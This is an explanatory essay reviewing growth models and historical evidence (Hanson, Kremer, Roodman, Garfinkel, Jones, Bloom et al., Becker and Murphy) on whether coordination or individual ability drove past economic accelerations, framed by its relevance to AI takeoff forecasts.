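# Collective Coordination or Individual Intelligence: What Caused Past Jumps in Economic Growth, and What It Implies for AI Takeoff

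## What are the two rival explanations of past economic transitions?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services people produce. For nearly all of human history, it was too slow to notice within a lifetime. It sped up greatly at a few points, especially after people began farming about 10,000 years ago and again with the Industrial Revolution. The textbook CORE Econ defines the Industrial Revolution as a wave of "technological advances and organizational changes" that began in eighteenth-century Britain.

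Economists, archaeologists and historians still disagree about why economic growth sped up in the past. Some credit better ways of working together and passing on knowledge, while others credit more capable people. The disagreement matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far greater effects on the world. If more capable people caused the earlier jumps in growth, more capable machines might cause another. If better organisation caused them, as Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, then a single highly capable machine may matter less than the way many machines and people work together.

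### Old brains, new output

People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours. The timeline in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* puts human brains within today's range of sizes by 300,000 years ago, and within today's range of shapes sometime between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about whether brains may have shrunk since, but neither side thinks they have grown. DeSilva and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, found an average of 1,458 cubic centimetres in 136 skulls from before the end of the last ice age, about 100 to 150 more than today's average. The anthropologists Villmoare and Grabowski disagree and think brain size has held steady for 300,000 years. UNLV's *No, human brain did not shrink 3000 years ago*, a summary of their critique, points out that the original dataset had only 23 skulls from the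 period that mattered.

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) is the usual source for world output over the very long run. In its more cautious series, output rose from $1.15 billion in 25,000 BC to $38,282 billion in 2000 (in 1990 dollars), a factor of about 33,000. Most of that increase came from population, which grew about 1,900-fold, from 3.34 million to 6.27 billion. Income per person grew about 18-fold, from $343 to $6,103. De Long's preferred series adds a fourfold bonus for goods that did not exist in 1800, which brings the total factor to more than 130,000.

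The early income figures deserve little trust. Nobody recorded incomes in 25,000 BC, so De Long inferred them almost entirely from estimates of population growth, using the relationship between income and population growth after 1820. In his 2014 reprint for Equitable Growth, he calls this making data up "out of thin air".

So bigger brains did not cause the growth. But people can become more capable without their brains getting bigger, and brain volume is a poor guide to what people can do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) cites a correlation of only about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence among living people, and warns that childhood nutrition and many other factors may confound even that.

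### Why better technology made more people

For most of the time since farming began, economies were Malthusian, meaning that better technology mainly produced more people and left income per person near its old level. Thomas Malthus made this argument in 1798. It assumes that land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before, and that population grows whenever people live above subsistence.

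CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives an example in which 1,500 farmers each grow 500 kg of grain, just enough to keep their numbers steady. A better plough raises the yield to 600 kg each. Families can now feed more children, so the population grows and the land per farmer shrinks until 2,100 farmers are growing 500 kg each. The total harvest has risen by 40 percent, but people eat no better than before.

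English wages fit the pattern fairly well. In the 1280s England had 4.9 million people, and the average wage was 61 percent of its 1860s level. The Black Death and its aftermath cut the population to 2.3 million by the 1490s, and wages climbed to 96 percent. By the 1610s the population was back to 4.7 million and wages were down to 57 percent. DeLong estimates in *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus* that human technology was about six times as good in 1500 as in 3000 BC, a gain of roughly 4 percent a century, and that the typical person was still not much better off.

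The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a Malthusian economy, because abler farmers and better-organised farmers both lead to more farmers rather than higher incomes. Flat incomes are therefore not evidence that people had stopped improving or organising.

It also matters whether a change raised the level of output or its growth rate. An economy that produces 100 units and grows at 0.07 percent a year, De Long's figure for world population between 5000 BC and 1345, doubles in about 1,000 years (70 divided by the percentage growth rate). With a one-off gain of 20 percent, from the plough for example, it would produce 240 units after 1,000 years instead of 200. If its growth rate doubled instead, it would produce 400, and the gap would keep widening. For about the first 260 years, though, the economy with the plough would produce more, so it is easy to mistake one kind of change for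 the other in a patchy archaeological record. The transitions in dispute are changes in the growth rate.

### What each side means

Individual capacity is what one person can work out or do with their own mind. Genes, food and teaching all contribute to it. A well-fed, literate child has more of it than the same child would have if hungry and unschooled.

Coordination is the way people combine their efforts and knowledge. It covers three things that can change separately:

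- **Division of labour.** People specialise and exchange what they make, so that a potter need not also farm.
- **Rules and institutions.** Property rights, courts, firms and scientific societies let strangers rely on one another, and they outlive the people in them.
- **Networks that spread knowledge.** Trade routes, apprenticeships and letters between scholars carry a technique from the place where someone found it to places where others can use it.

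Population size is distinct from both coordination and individual intelligence. Ten isolated valleys of 500 people each have as many inhabitants as one trading region of 5,000, but far less coordination. More people may speed up growth just by supplying more inventors, even if nobody is more intelligent and nothing is reorganised. De Long notes that until 1950 the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its size, which is about what one would expect if population size alone drove growth. Outside causes, such as a warmer climate or accessible coal, could also change what the same people, organised in the same way, can produce.

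The writer Magnus Vinding separates two meanings of "intelligence" that are often confused: individual cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the moon takes a great deal of ability to achieve goals, but no individual has the cognitive abilities to do it alone. Both sides agree that individual abilities are part of the ability to achieve goals, but they disagree about how large a part. If the two meanings are confused, "intelligence drove growth" becomes true by definition, because growth is a rise in what people can achieve, and the claim then gives no information about individual minds.

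### The case for coordination

In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that every great acceleration in economic growth began with a "meta-innovation", an improvement in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. Each one started a new growth mode, a long period of roughly steady exponential growth. Hanson had earlier described economic history as a sequence of such modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Ordinary innovations are small and frequent, so they average out into steady growth. He thinks there have been four meta-innovations, all of them huge.

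| What began | Doubling time afterwards | Hanson's proposed cause | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving life | 30 million years (largest brain size) | Natural selection, which spreads innovations through reproduction | "clearly" |
| Human culture | 250,000 years (population) | People learned to copy the better behaviour of others | "somewhat clearly" |
| Farming | 1,000 years (population) | Denser, settled populations turned scattered links into one connected network of long-distance travel, trade and conquest | "plausibly, though hardly surely" |
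| Industry | 15 years (output) | Science: long-distance networks of experts who shared techniques through mathematics and Latin | "least certain", "my bet" |

On his reading, all four are better ways to spread innovations rather than create them. If each band of foragers meets only a few others, a good idea may die out with the people who had it. If bands have enough links, the same idea can reach everyone, who can then build on it, even if the rate of invention per person doesn't change.

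Hanson is less confident about the more recent entries in his table, even though the records are best there, which he finds odd himself. The measure of growth also changes from brain size to population to output, so the doubling times are not strictly comparable. His account is narrower than the coordination thesis as a whole, because it rests on networks and barely covers specialisation or property rights. A reader commenting on the post questions the split between spreading and creating, arguing that natural selection generates variation in the act of copying. That seems right for biology, and it plausibly holds for culture too, since people who copy a technique often alter it.

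Other support comes from the study of invention. *What makes us smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, and notes that people often invent the same thing independently, such as calculus, the telephone, and the theory of natural selection. On this view, once the necessary ideas are in circulation, someone will combine them. This is good evidence that no particular genius was necessary, but much weaker evidence that genius was unnecessary, since Newton and Leibniz, who each arrived at calculus, were both geniuses.

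### The case for individual capacity

Every human network consists of human brains, and no other animal has built anything comparable. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, but they have no trade routes or language. Yudkowsky made this case while writing about AI, continuing an argument with Hanson that dated from 2008. He claims that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He therefore ranks adding more minds as the least helpful way to increase brainpower, making minds larger or faster as more helpful, and designing them better as the most helpful.

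His reasons come partly from computing. A fast processor can simulate many slow ones running in parallel, but the reverse is not always true. Splitting a processor into ten parts joined by low-bandwidth connections never improves its performance and often makes it far worse. By analogy, he expects that having ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth the size would probably bring no net gain. He admits to "considerable handwaving" here, and the analogy leaves out what a society of specialists can do that no single member could. Still, people can share only limited information by talking, so adding people does not help with a problem that one person must hold in mind all at once.

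Coordination may itself depend on individuals' mental abilities. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups. According to the social brain hypothesis of Robin Dunbar and colleagues, this is because keeping track of who is allied with whom is hard mental work, so the brain limits the size of a coherent group. On this view, larger brains made larger societies possible. *From Pleistocene to Holocene* applies the hypothesis to early villages in southwest Asia.

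Small gains in ability can also have large effects. If a technique has twenty steps, a learner who copies each step correctly 95 percent of the time gets the whole thing right about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the success rate is 82 percent. That could be the difference between a craft that dies out and one that accumulates improvements. Small gains also produce more exceptional people. If ability follows a bell curve, raising the average by a fifth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in daily life, nearly doubles the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average. This matters a lot if a handful of engineers and scholars do most of the inventing.

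The comparison with chimpanzees shows that human brains were necessary for farming and industry, but not what changed 10,000 or 250 years ago, when people already had those brains. Hanson can accept that human brains were necessary without weakening his own explanation. He more or less does so in a later interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, where he says that perhaps there could be no culture without big brains, but that big brains without culture would achieve far less. To explain the later transitions, a defender of the individual thesis needs to identify a change in people at about the right time, whether through selection, food or schooling. A defender of coordination likewise needs to identify a change in organisation, and cannot just observe that farmers and factory workers cooperated.

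### Four tests

A proposed cause has to come before the acceleration, but not too long before. Modern brain shape does not work as a direct trigger for farming because it was in place at least 25,000 years earlier. Hanson estimates that each transition took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so a gradual rise in ability or trade would have to cross some threshold to produce a change that fast.

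Growth should speed up where the cause was present or strongest. Hanson's network of experts extended across Europe, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Either the network was denser or more useful there, or it also needed something local, such as British institutions, craftsmen or coal.

If a society had the supposed cause and its growth did not take off, the cause was at most one ingredient. This test is a problem for the coordination thesis. Hanson himself notes in an addendum that language, writing, and electronic computing and communication did not seem to change the growth rate when they appeared, even though they are some of the best tools ever invented for spreading knowledge. He suggests that they were enabling factors, insufficient on their own. That may well be true, but a theory is hard to refute if every failure can be reclassified as a precursor, so its proponents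 need to specify in advance what the missing ingredient was. Proponents of the individual thesis need to do the same for societies where capable, well-taught people lived for centuries without an industrial revolution.

**Reverse causation** is possible because growth pays for food, schools, cities and scientific societies, so a rise in any of them may be a result of growth rather than its source. Hanson thinks population density helped to start farming, but farming also raises density by feeding more people on the same land. The same problem applies to brains. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that the division of labour and cooperation with unrelated people came first among foragers, and that the mental abilities behind culture evolved as adaptations to that way of life. In Dunbar's hypothesis, larger brains support larger groups. Each could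 have raised the other in turn, in which case the useful evidence is about which changed first before each acceleration.

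## Does the long record of output show sudden jumps in growth?

Looking for what changed just before each acceleration only makes sense if there were separate accelerations. Some economists think growth has been speeding up all along, because a larger economy grows faster, and that the rises of farming and industry were parts of one long acceleration. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by sudden accelerations. Both sides agree that the economy grows far faster now than it did in 5000 BC, but they disagree about the path in between, where the data are poor.

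### Where the ancient numbers come from

Estimates of world output in the distant past multiply a guess about population by a guess about income per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) puts output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion by multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. In an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked, Roodman points out that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800. The income guess therefore can't be wildly wrong, and most of the uncertainty is about population.

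Historians can use Roman and Chinese censuses for the last 2,200 years, but they rely on archaeology and anthropology for earlier periods. Most economists take their population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Rival estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since later authors mostly copied or adjusted earlier ones. Roodman uses error margins of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

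Further back, one mistake can matter a lot. Robin Hanson's growth model, described below, has only two data points before 10,000 BC, and one of them is the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people. Roodman multiplied the population density in Weiss's paper by the inhabited area it gives and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was wrong.

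The income estimates also have problems. De Long relied on a link between income and population growth that comes from a period when the world was already escaping the Malthusian trap. The economic historian Angus Maddison later published estimates in which world income per person fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise between 1 and 1000 and a small one between 1000 and 1500. Roodman starts from Maddison's figures and assumes that income rose and fell with population in the years between them. But this makes average income fall slightly after the Black Death, when European incomes probably rose.

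### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson treats the world economy as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Suppose an old economy of 99 units doubles every 909 years, and a new one of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. At first the total grows about 0.12 percent a year. After roughly a century the new economy overtakes the old one, and the total is growing about 2.4 percent a year. Growth in the total speeds up because the faster-growing economy makes up more of it. So the cause of a new growth mode may be much older than the jump that appears in the record.

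The numbers below come from the May 2000 revision of Hanson's paper, although a substantially newer version followed that October. He fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps speeding up as the economy gets larger, had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

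One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious way of life. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum could not bend slowly enough between farming and industry. Hanson therefore tried a formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists use to describe how easily one thing can stand in for another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, total output is the sum of x and y. As a gets larger, the total approaches the larger of the two, so the switch becomes nearly instant. When a is below 1, the two modes complement each other and the transition is slow. With this formula, Hanson needed only three modes and got an average error of 1.7 percent.

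| Mode | Doubling time | Annual growth | Began to dominate | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.076% | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

An economy that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. The world economy would eventually grow at 11.6 percent a year if the industrial transition ran to completion, but it has never grown that fast, and in Hanson's fit the transition is only half finished in 2020. He put the actual doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year, which is about 60 times the farming rate.

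In this model, farming replaced foraging sharply, which makes sense because both needed the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. The formula implies that the new mode's weight in the overall growth rate rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 2,400 years for farming and about 430 years for industry. The industrial transition took fewer years, but 430 years is long enough for 68 doublings at industry's own growth rate, while the farming transition was long enough for fewer than three at farming's. So even in the best-known model of separate modes, the Industrial Revolution was gradual relative to the growth rate it produced.

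The close fit is less impressive than it looks because each of Hanson's formulas has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. An average error below 2 percent also means little when the early data could easily be off by 75 percent. In a fairer test, Hanson fitted both formulas to data from before 1900 and used them to forecast growth in the twentieth century. The plain sum gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, but the CES version he prefers gave only 22-fold.

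Hanson also projected that if a fourth mode sped growth up as much as earlier ones had, the economy would double every one to two weeks, or in a matter of days according to the abstract of his later version. The May forecast rests on three past speed-ups, the first of which comes from a comparison with the growth of animal brains.

### Growth that feeds on population

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer models growth without modes. He starts from the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population, and adds that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many people there are. Because everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves.

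The mathematics is short. Output is A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. People multiply until income per person is back at subsistence, so a 1 percent improvement in technology supports a 1/(1 − α) percent larger population. If α is two-thirds, that is 3 percent. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is each person's research productivity. Putting these together:

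growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite within 2,000 years. Kremer avoids this absurd result by letting incomes rise gradually as growth accelerates. Richer people eventually have fewer children, and population growth slows.

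The long record fits the formula fairly well. Across 37 periods since 1 million BC, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, until the growth rate began to fall in the late twentieth century. Kremer found no break around 1800 in the whole series, but he could find one when he stopped at 1960, before the slowdown. He suggests that research productivity may have risen around 1800, either for social and economic reasons or because of a cluster of related inventions. His model of smooth acceleration therefore still allows for a distinct change during the Industrial Revolution.

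His other test uses the melting of the ice caps around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded the land bridges and left five regions with almost no contact until after Columbus. If population drives technology, the regions that began with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster in technology.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's calculated density |
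|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24.

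That calculation favors his theory by treating every ordering as equally likely. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which alone might produce the same ranking. The calculated densities are roughly right for Australia and Tasmania, but the Americas were about six times as densely populated as calculated. Kremer also assumes that ideas spread instantly within each region. The Old World had more people than Tasmania, and those people also had far more others to learn from, so we can't tell from his test which of the two mattered.

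### Adding luck to the curve

Roodman keeps Kremer's feedback loop but applies it to output and adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions. In his model, the growth rate of output is s × Y^B, plus a random term and a constant that allows for decay. Y is output, s measures how much of their output people invest and how well they invest it, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and accelerates if B is above 0, as in Kremer's simple model, where B is 1.

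Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast, leaving aside shocks and decay. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a simpler analysis of De Long's series, gives a range equivalent to 0.5 to 0.75. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on much the same population figures.

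To see whether bad data could be responsible, Roodman raised all the early figures by their margins of error, then lowered them all by the same margins. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But growth rates depend on the differences between successive figures, so an error that made one figure too high and the next too low would be more damaging than the errors he tested, which all ran in the same direction.

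In this model, luck can shift the timing of explosive growth by thousands of years. Roodman simulated twenty histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. In one, growth exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. If the model is even roughly right, the date of the Industrial Revolution needs less explaining than historians usually suppose.

The Industrial Revolution was larger than Roodman's model would predict. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of those paths. One such result could be chance, since one outcome in twenty is that high. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he had updated the model with the earlier data. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.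 Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model implies.

In the model's projection, output reaches infinity in about 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this will happen. He takes it as a sign that the model leaves out something important, such as limited natural resources, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

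Ben Garfinkel re-examined the underlying data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological datasets, including radiocarbon evidence on early farmers, seemed to him at least weakly inconsistent with smooth acceleration. When he fitted a growth equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, the exponent could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Because that range includes zero, the pre-industrial data don't rule out plain exponential growth.

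This is a serious problem for the smooth view. The speedup in growth after 1700 was already well known, but a long-standing trend should also show up before then, and the evidence for it is weakest in that period.

Garfinkel leans towards thinking there was some kind of break in growth, mainly because foraging, farming and industrial economies seem to work so differently. For example, foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much equipment, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. He also notes that countries today grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to population, and that growth can surge when an obstacle such as bad government goes away.

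Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much. Whether they show growth speeding up depends on the uncertain figure for the year 0. He calculated that if the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same pace would have multiplied it about 100 times over the earlier period. That is quite believable, so growth need not have sped up.

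Christiano still preferred the smooth curve. He thinks that a model with fewer adjustable numbers deserves more trust before any data are considered, and that the data from after 1500, which are better, show a continuous rise in growth that a series of three exponentials fits terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look continuous, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population an unusual boost in those years. His answer is reasonable, but if a break can take three centuries and follow any shape, it is hard to see what data could count against it.

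Roodman replied with a different complaint, that much of Garfinkel's analysis tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (a B of 1), when any B above 0 gives accelerating growth. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman also thought neither side could properly compare curves without saying how large and how random the errors around them should be, since any curve fits if the errors can be anything. But he was open to the idea that growth came in episodes, and his own results for the nineteenth century suggest it did.

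Garfinkel ended up considering the two shapes about equally plausible, which seems right for the period before 1500. The case for a real break is stronger for the Industrial Revolution, where the data are better and Roodman's model underpredicts growth three times in a row.

### What the shape can and cannot explain

If growth accelerates smoothly, nothing special has to happen to start a transition. In Kremer's model, growth was faster in 1800 than in 1600 because there were 900 million people instead of 545 million. Farming and the steam engine were important inventions, but people would have come up with something comparable before long. The question is then why larger economies grow faster. If growth came in separate modes, each break needs its own cause, and a good explanation has to account for its timing.

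The choice between the two shapes matters less for whether growth could speed up again. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that growth could accelerate again this century under either shape, though he thinks the argument is somewhat weaker if growth came in modes.

We can't tell from either shape what drove growth. Kremer's formula works equally well whether more people means more inventors or closer contact and more specialisation, which the economist Simon Kuznets thought was why innovation clusters in cities. Better schooling and better scientific societies would each raise research productivity and produce the same curve. The word "technology" doesn't separate these causes either, because in growth models it covers anything that lets a society get more output from the same inputs, including, as Roodman pointed out to Garfinkel, institutions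 and culture.

A sharp break would not settle the matter either. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In that case gradual population growth could set off a sudden change, with no reorganisation beforehand. As evidence that science drove the industrial mode, he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double, and that the economy later reached a similar pace. He says this supports his explanation "only weakly". The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, so a similar match could equally support an explanation based on skilled individuals.

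## What do growth models say about abler people, more people and better organisation?

Growth economists describe the search for new ideas with an idea production function, a formula for how many ideas a society finds in a year. The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, used one to simulate the last 27,000 years. His version has a single term for the number of people looking for ideas. Splitting that term into three makes room for the rival explanations:

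new ideas per year = δ × (q × c × L)^λ × A^φ

- L is the number of people looking for new ideas. Today they are mostly researchers and engineers, but farmers who tinkered with their methods count too.
- q is their average ability.
- c is how well their efforts fit together. It is higher if they specialise and hear about each other's results.
- A is the stock of existing ideas. If A doubles, the same workers on the same land produce twice as much.
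- λ is the payoff to extra effort. If it is 1, twice the effort finds twice as many ideas. Jones uses 0.75, because people working at the same time often find the same thing, so twice the effort finds only 68 percent more.
- φ is the effect of old ideas on the search for new ones. It is above zero if old ideas help, as microscopes helped biologists, and below zero if people found the easy ideas first and left the hard ones.
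- δ is a constant that sets the units.

In this formula, q and c appear only as a product, so a thousand people who are each twice as able find as many ideas as a thousand ordinary people who are twice as well organised. Someone who knows only the growth rate and the number of people can at best work out q × c. Separating q from c requires direct evidence about people, such as their schooling and diet, or about organisation, such as markets and scientific societies.

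This symmetry is an assumption, and people on both sides could object to it. Multiplying ability by headcount implies that ten ordinary people can always replace one who is ten times as able. Yudkowsky denies this, claiming that no number of chimpanzees could match one human. Also, c probably changes with L, since ten thousand people are harder to organise than ten. The formula is most reliable for modest changes among people who are similar.

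### What happens after a one-off doubling

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate = δ × (q × c × L)^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If λ is 1 and q or c doubles once and then stays constant, the growth rate immediately doubles. But A then rises faster, and as long as φ is below 1, a larger A pulls the growth rate back down. A society that knows twice as much has to find twice as many new ideas each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate, but with φ = 0.5, its extra knowledge helps it find only 41 percent more.

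Growth returns to its old rate once A^(1 − φ) is twice what it would otherwise have been. Knowledge is then 2^(1/(1 − φ)) times what it would have been without the doubling. In both columns below, knowledge was growing 2 percent a year before the doubling, and the number of researchers keeps growing at its old pace.

| | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in researchers behind the original 2 percent | 1% | 6% |
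| Growth of knowledge just after the doubling | 4% | 4% |
| Years until growth has fallen to 2.7 percent | 69 | 12 |
| Lasting gain in knowledge | 4 times as much | 26% more |

Even a fourfold gain in knowledge is only a change in level. On these assumptions, neither a single improvement in human brains 100,000 years ago nor a single improvement in organisation, such as the invention of markets, could explain why growth was faster in 1900 than in 1700.

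### What makes a jump in growth last

If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate would not depend on A and the doubling would last forever. An exact value of 1 would be a remarkable coincidence, so most explanations need either an input that keeps rising or a feedback from ideas to one of the inputs.

With φ = 0.5, permanently raising growth from 2 to 4 percent means that q × c × L has to grow 2 percent a year instead of 1. Population growth can supply that for a while. Ability would soon run into limits. If it alone supplied the extra percentage point, people would be about 20 times as able after 300 years. Coordination may have more room to rise, because trade and specialisation can spread as the population grows, but it can't keep rising for ever either.

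Feedback from technology to population is more promising. In Kremer's model, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people if land accounts for a third of output. L then rises with the cube of A, and with λ = 1 the growth rate becomes proportional to q × c × A^(2 + φ).

With this feedback, a one-off doubling of ability or coordination permanently doubles the growth rate when φ = −2, because the power of A is then zero. Without the feedback, the same doubling left only a 26 percent gain in the worked example. With φ above −2, growth accelerates anyway, and the doubling halves the wait for every later level of technology. With φ below −2, the burst of growth still fades. A society that turns better technology into more people can therefore get much more out of the same improvement than a modern one, where richer people have fewer children. Models of AI automation restore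 the feedback by letting output pay for more machines that do research.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

So a lot depends on φ. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated something close to it by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

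In an earlier working version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity, meaning the percentage growth that a given amount of research yields, fell by 5.3 percent a year across the whole American economy between 1930 and 2015. They calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Research productivity fell about 3.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in A, which implies a φ of about −2.4 if λ is 1. At that value, a one-off doubling of q or c would leave knowledge only 23 percent higher.

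Chip density, by contrast, grew 35 percent a year while research productivity fell about 7 percent, so φ is around 0.8, and the same doubling would eventually make chips 32 times as dense. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because companies added researchers so quickly, even though each advance made the next only slightly harder.

Allowing for duplicated work makes little difference to the result for the whole economy. With λ at 0.75, research productivity falls 4.1 percent a year, and the lasting gain from a doubling is about 22 percent.

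The larger uncertainty is why research productivity fell. The estimate of φ assumes that ideas got harder to find, but Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may have turned to research that protects their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have lowered productivity. Either would be closer to a fall in c than to a shortage of easy ideas, so the true φ would be higher. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a later article in Asterisk, challenges the whole interpretation. The estimate also comes from 85 years of American history, so it is a weak guide to the ancient world.

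### The cost of coordinating specialists

In the formula, c is simply assumed. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of a 1992 article, explain what might determine it. They assume that making anything takes many tasks, all of them necessary, and that workers start out identical. People who take on fewer tasks get better at them, but larger teams have more shirking, more misunderstandings and more opportunities for one member to extract concessions from the others. Teams therefore grow until the gain from further specialisation equals the extra cost of coordination.

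Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour. Becker and Murphy think coordination costs usually limit it before market size does. They argue that if market size were the limit, the several pin factories in Smith's England would have merged and specialised further.

To illustrate the model, suppose each member of a team of n people produces √(H × n) units and loses 0.05 × n units to coordination. H is general knowledge, which starts at 1.

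| | Best team size | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 5 |
| If coordination costs halve | 400 | 10 |
| If general knowledge doubles | 200 | 10 |

Either change doubles output per person, so we can't tell from output alone which one happened. We might be able to tell from records of specialisation, because teams would be much larger if easier coordination caused the gain.

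When the team in the example can grow, each doubling of knowledge doubles output. If the team had to stay at 100 people, each doubling would bring a smaller proportional gain, and the fourth would raise output per person only from 23 to 35. Becker and Murphy assume that whatever people produce and don't consume becomes the next period's knowledge, so higher output can in turn increase knowledge. Growth then dies out if the link between knowledge and specialisation is below a certain strength, stays steady at that strength, and accelerates above it. In the steady case, a one-off fall in coordination costs, perhaps because courts begin to enforce contracts, raises the growth rate itself by making knowledge more worth acquiring.

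This is probably the clearest account of how better organisation could cause lasting growth, but it doesn't show that better organisation did so. Becker and Murphy don't measure coordination costs, and they note that standard growth accounting puts these in the "residual" along with new technology. They also admit that many of their examples could be reinterpreted as effects of market size. Their figures on specialisation don't show which way causation runs. In the nineteenth century probably no more than 15 percent of doctors were specialists, against over 75 percent of American doctors when they wrote, but they attribute much of this kind of change to the growth of knowledge.

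Their assumption of identical workers also makes the two explanations harder to separate. They accept that people differ at birth but think the differences produced by specialisation matter far more. A surgeon is good at surgery largely because other people do everything else. If they are right, some apparent individual ability comes from organisation.

### Paying people to invent

Jones focuses on institutions that determine how much inventors earn, such as patents, prizes and royal patrons. He calls the share of output that goes to inventors π. Since people in his model can move freely between inventing and ordinary work, π is also the share of workers who look for ideas. He takes π and the amount of land as given. Population and income then depend on how people divide their time between work and children, and on death rates, which fall as people get richer.

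With π fixed at half a percent, the simulated economy grows very slowly for thousands of years and then takes off around the time of the Industrial Revolution. So in the model, at least for the values Jones chose, something like an industrial revolution was inevitable even without any improvement in institutions.

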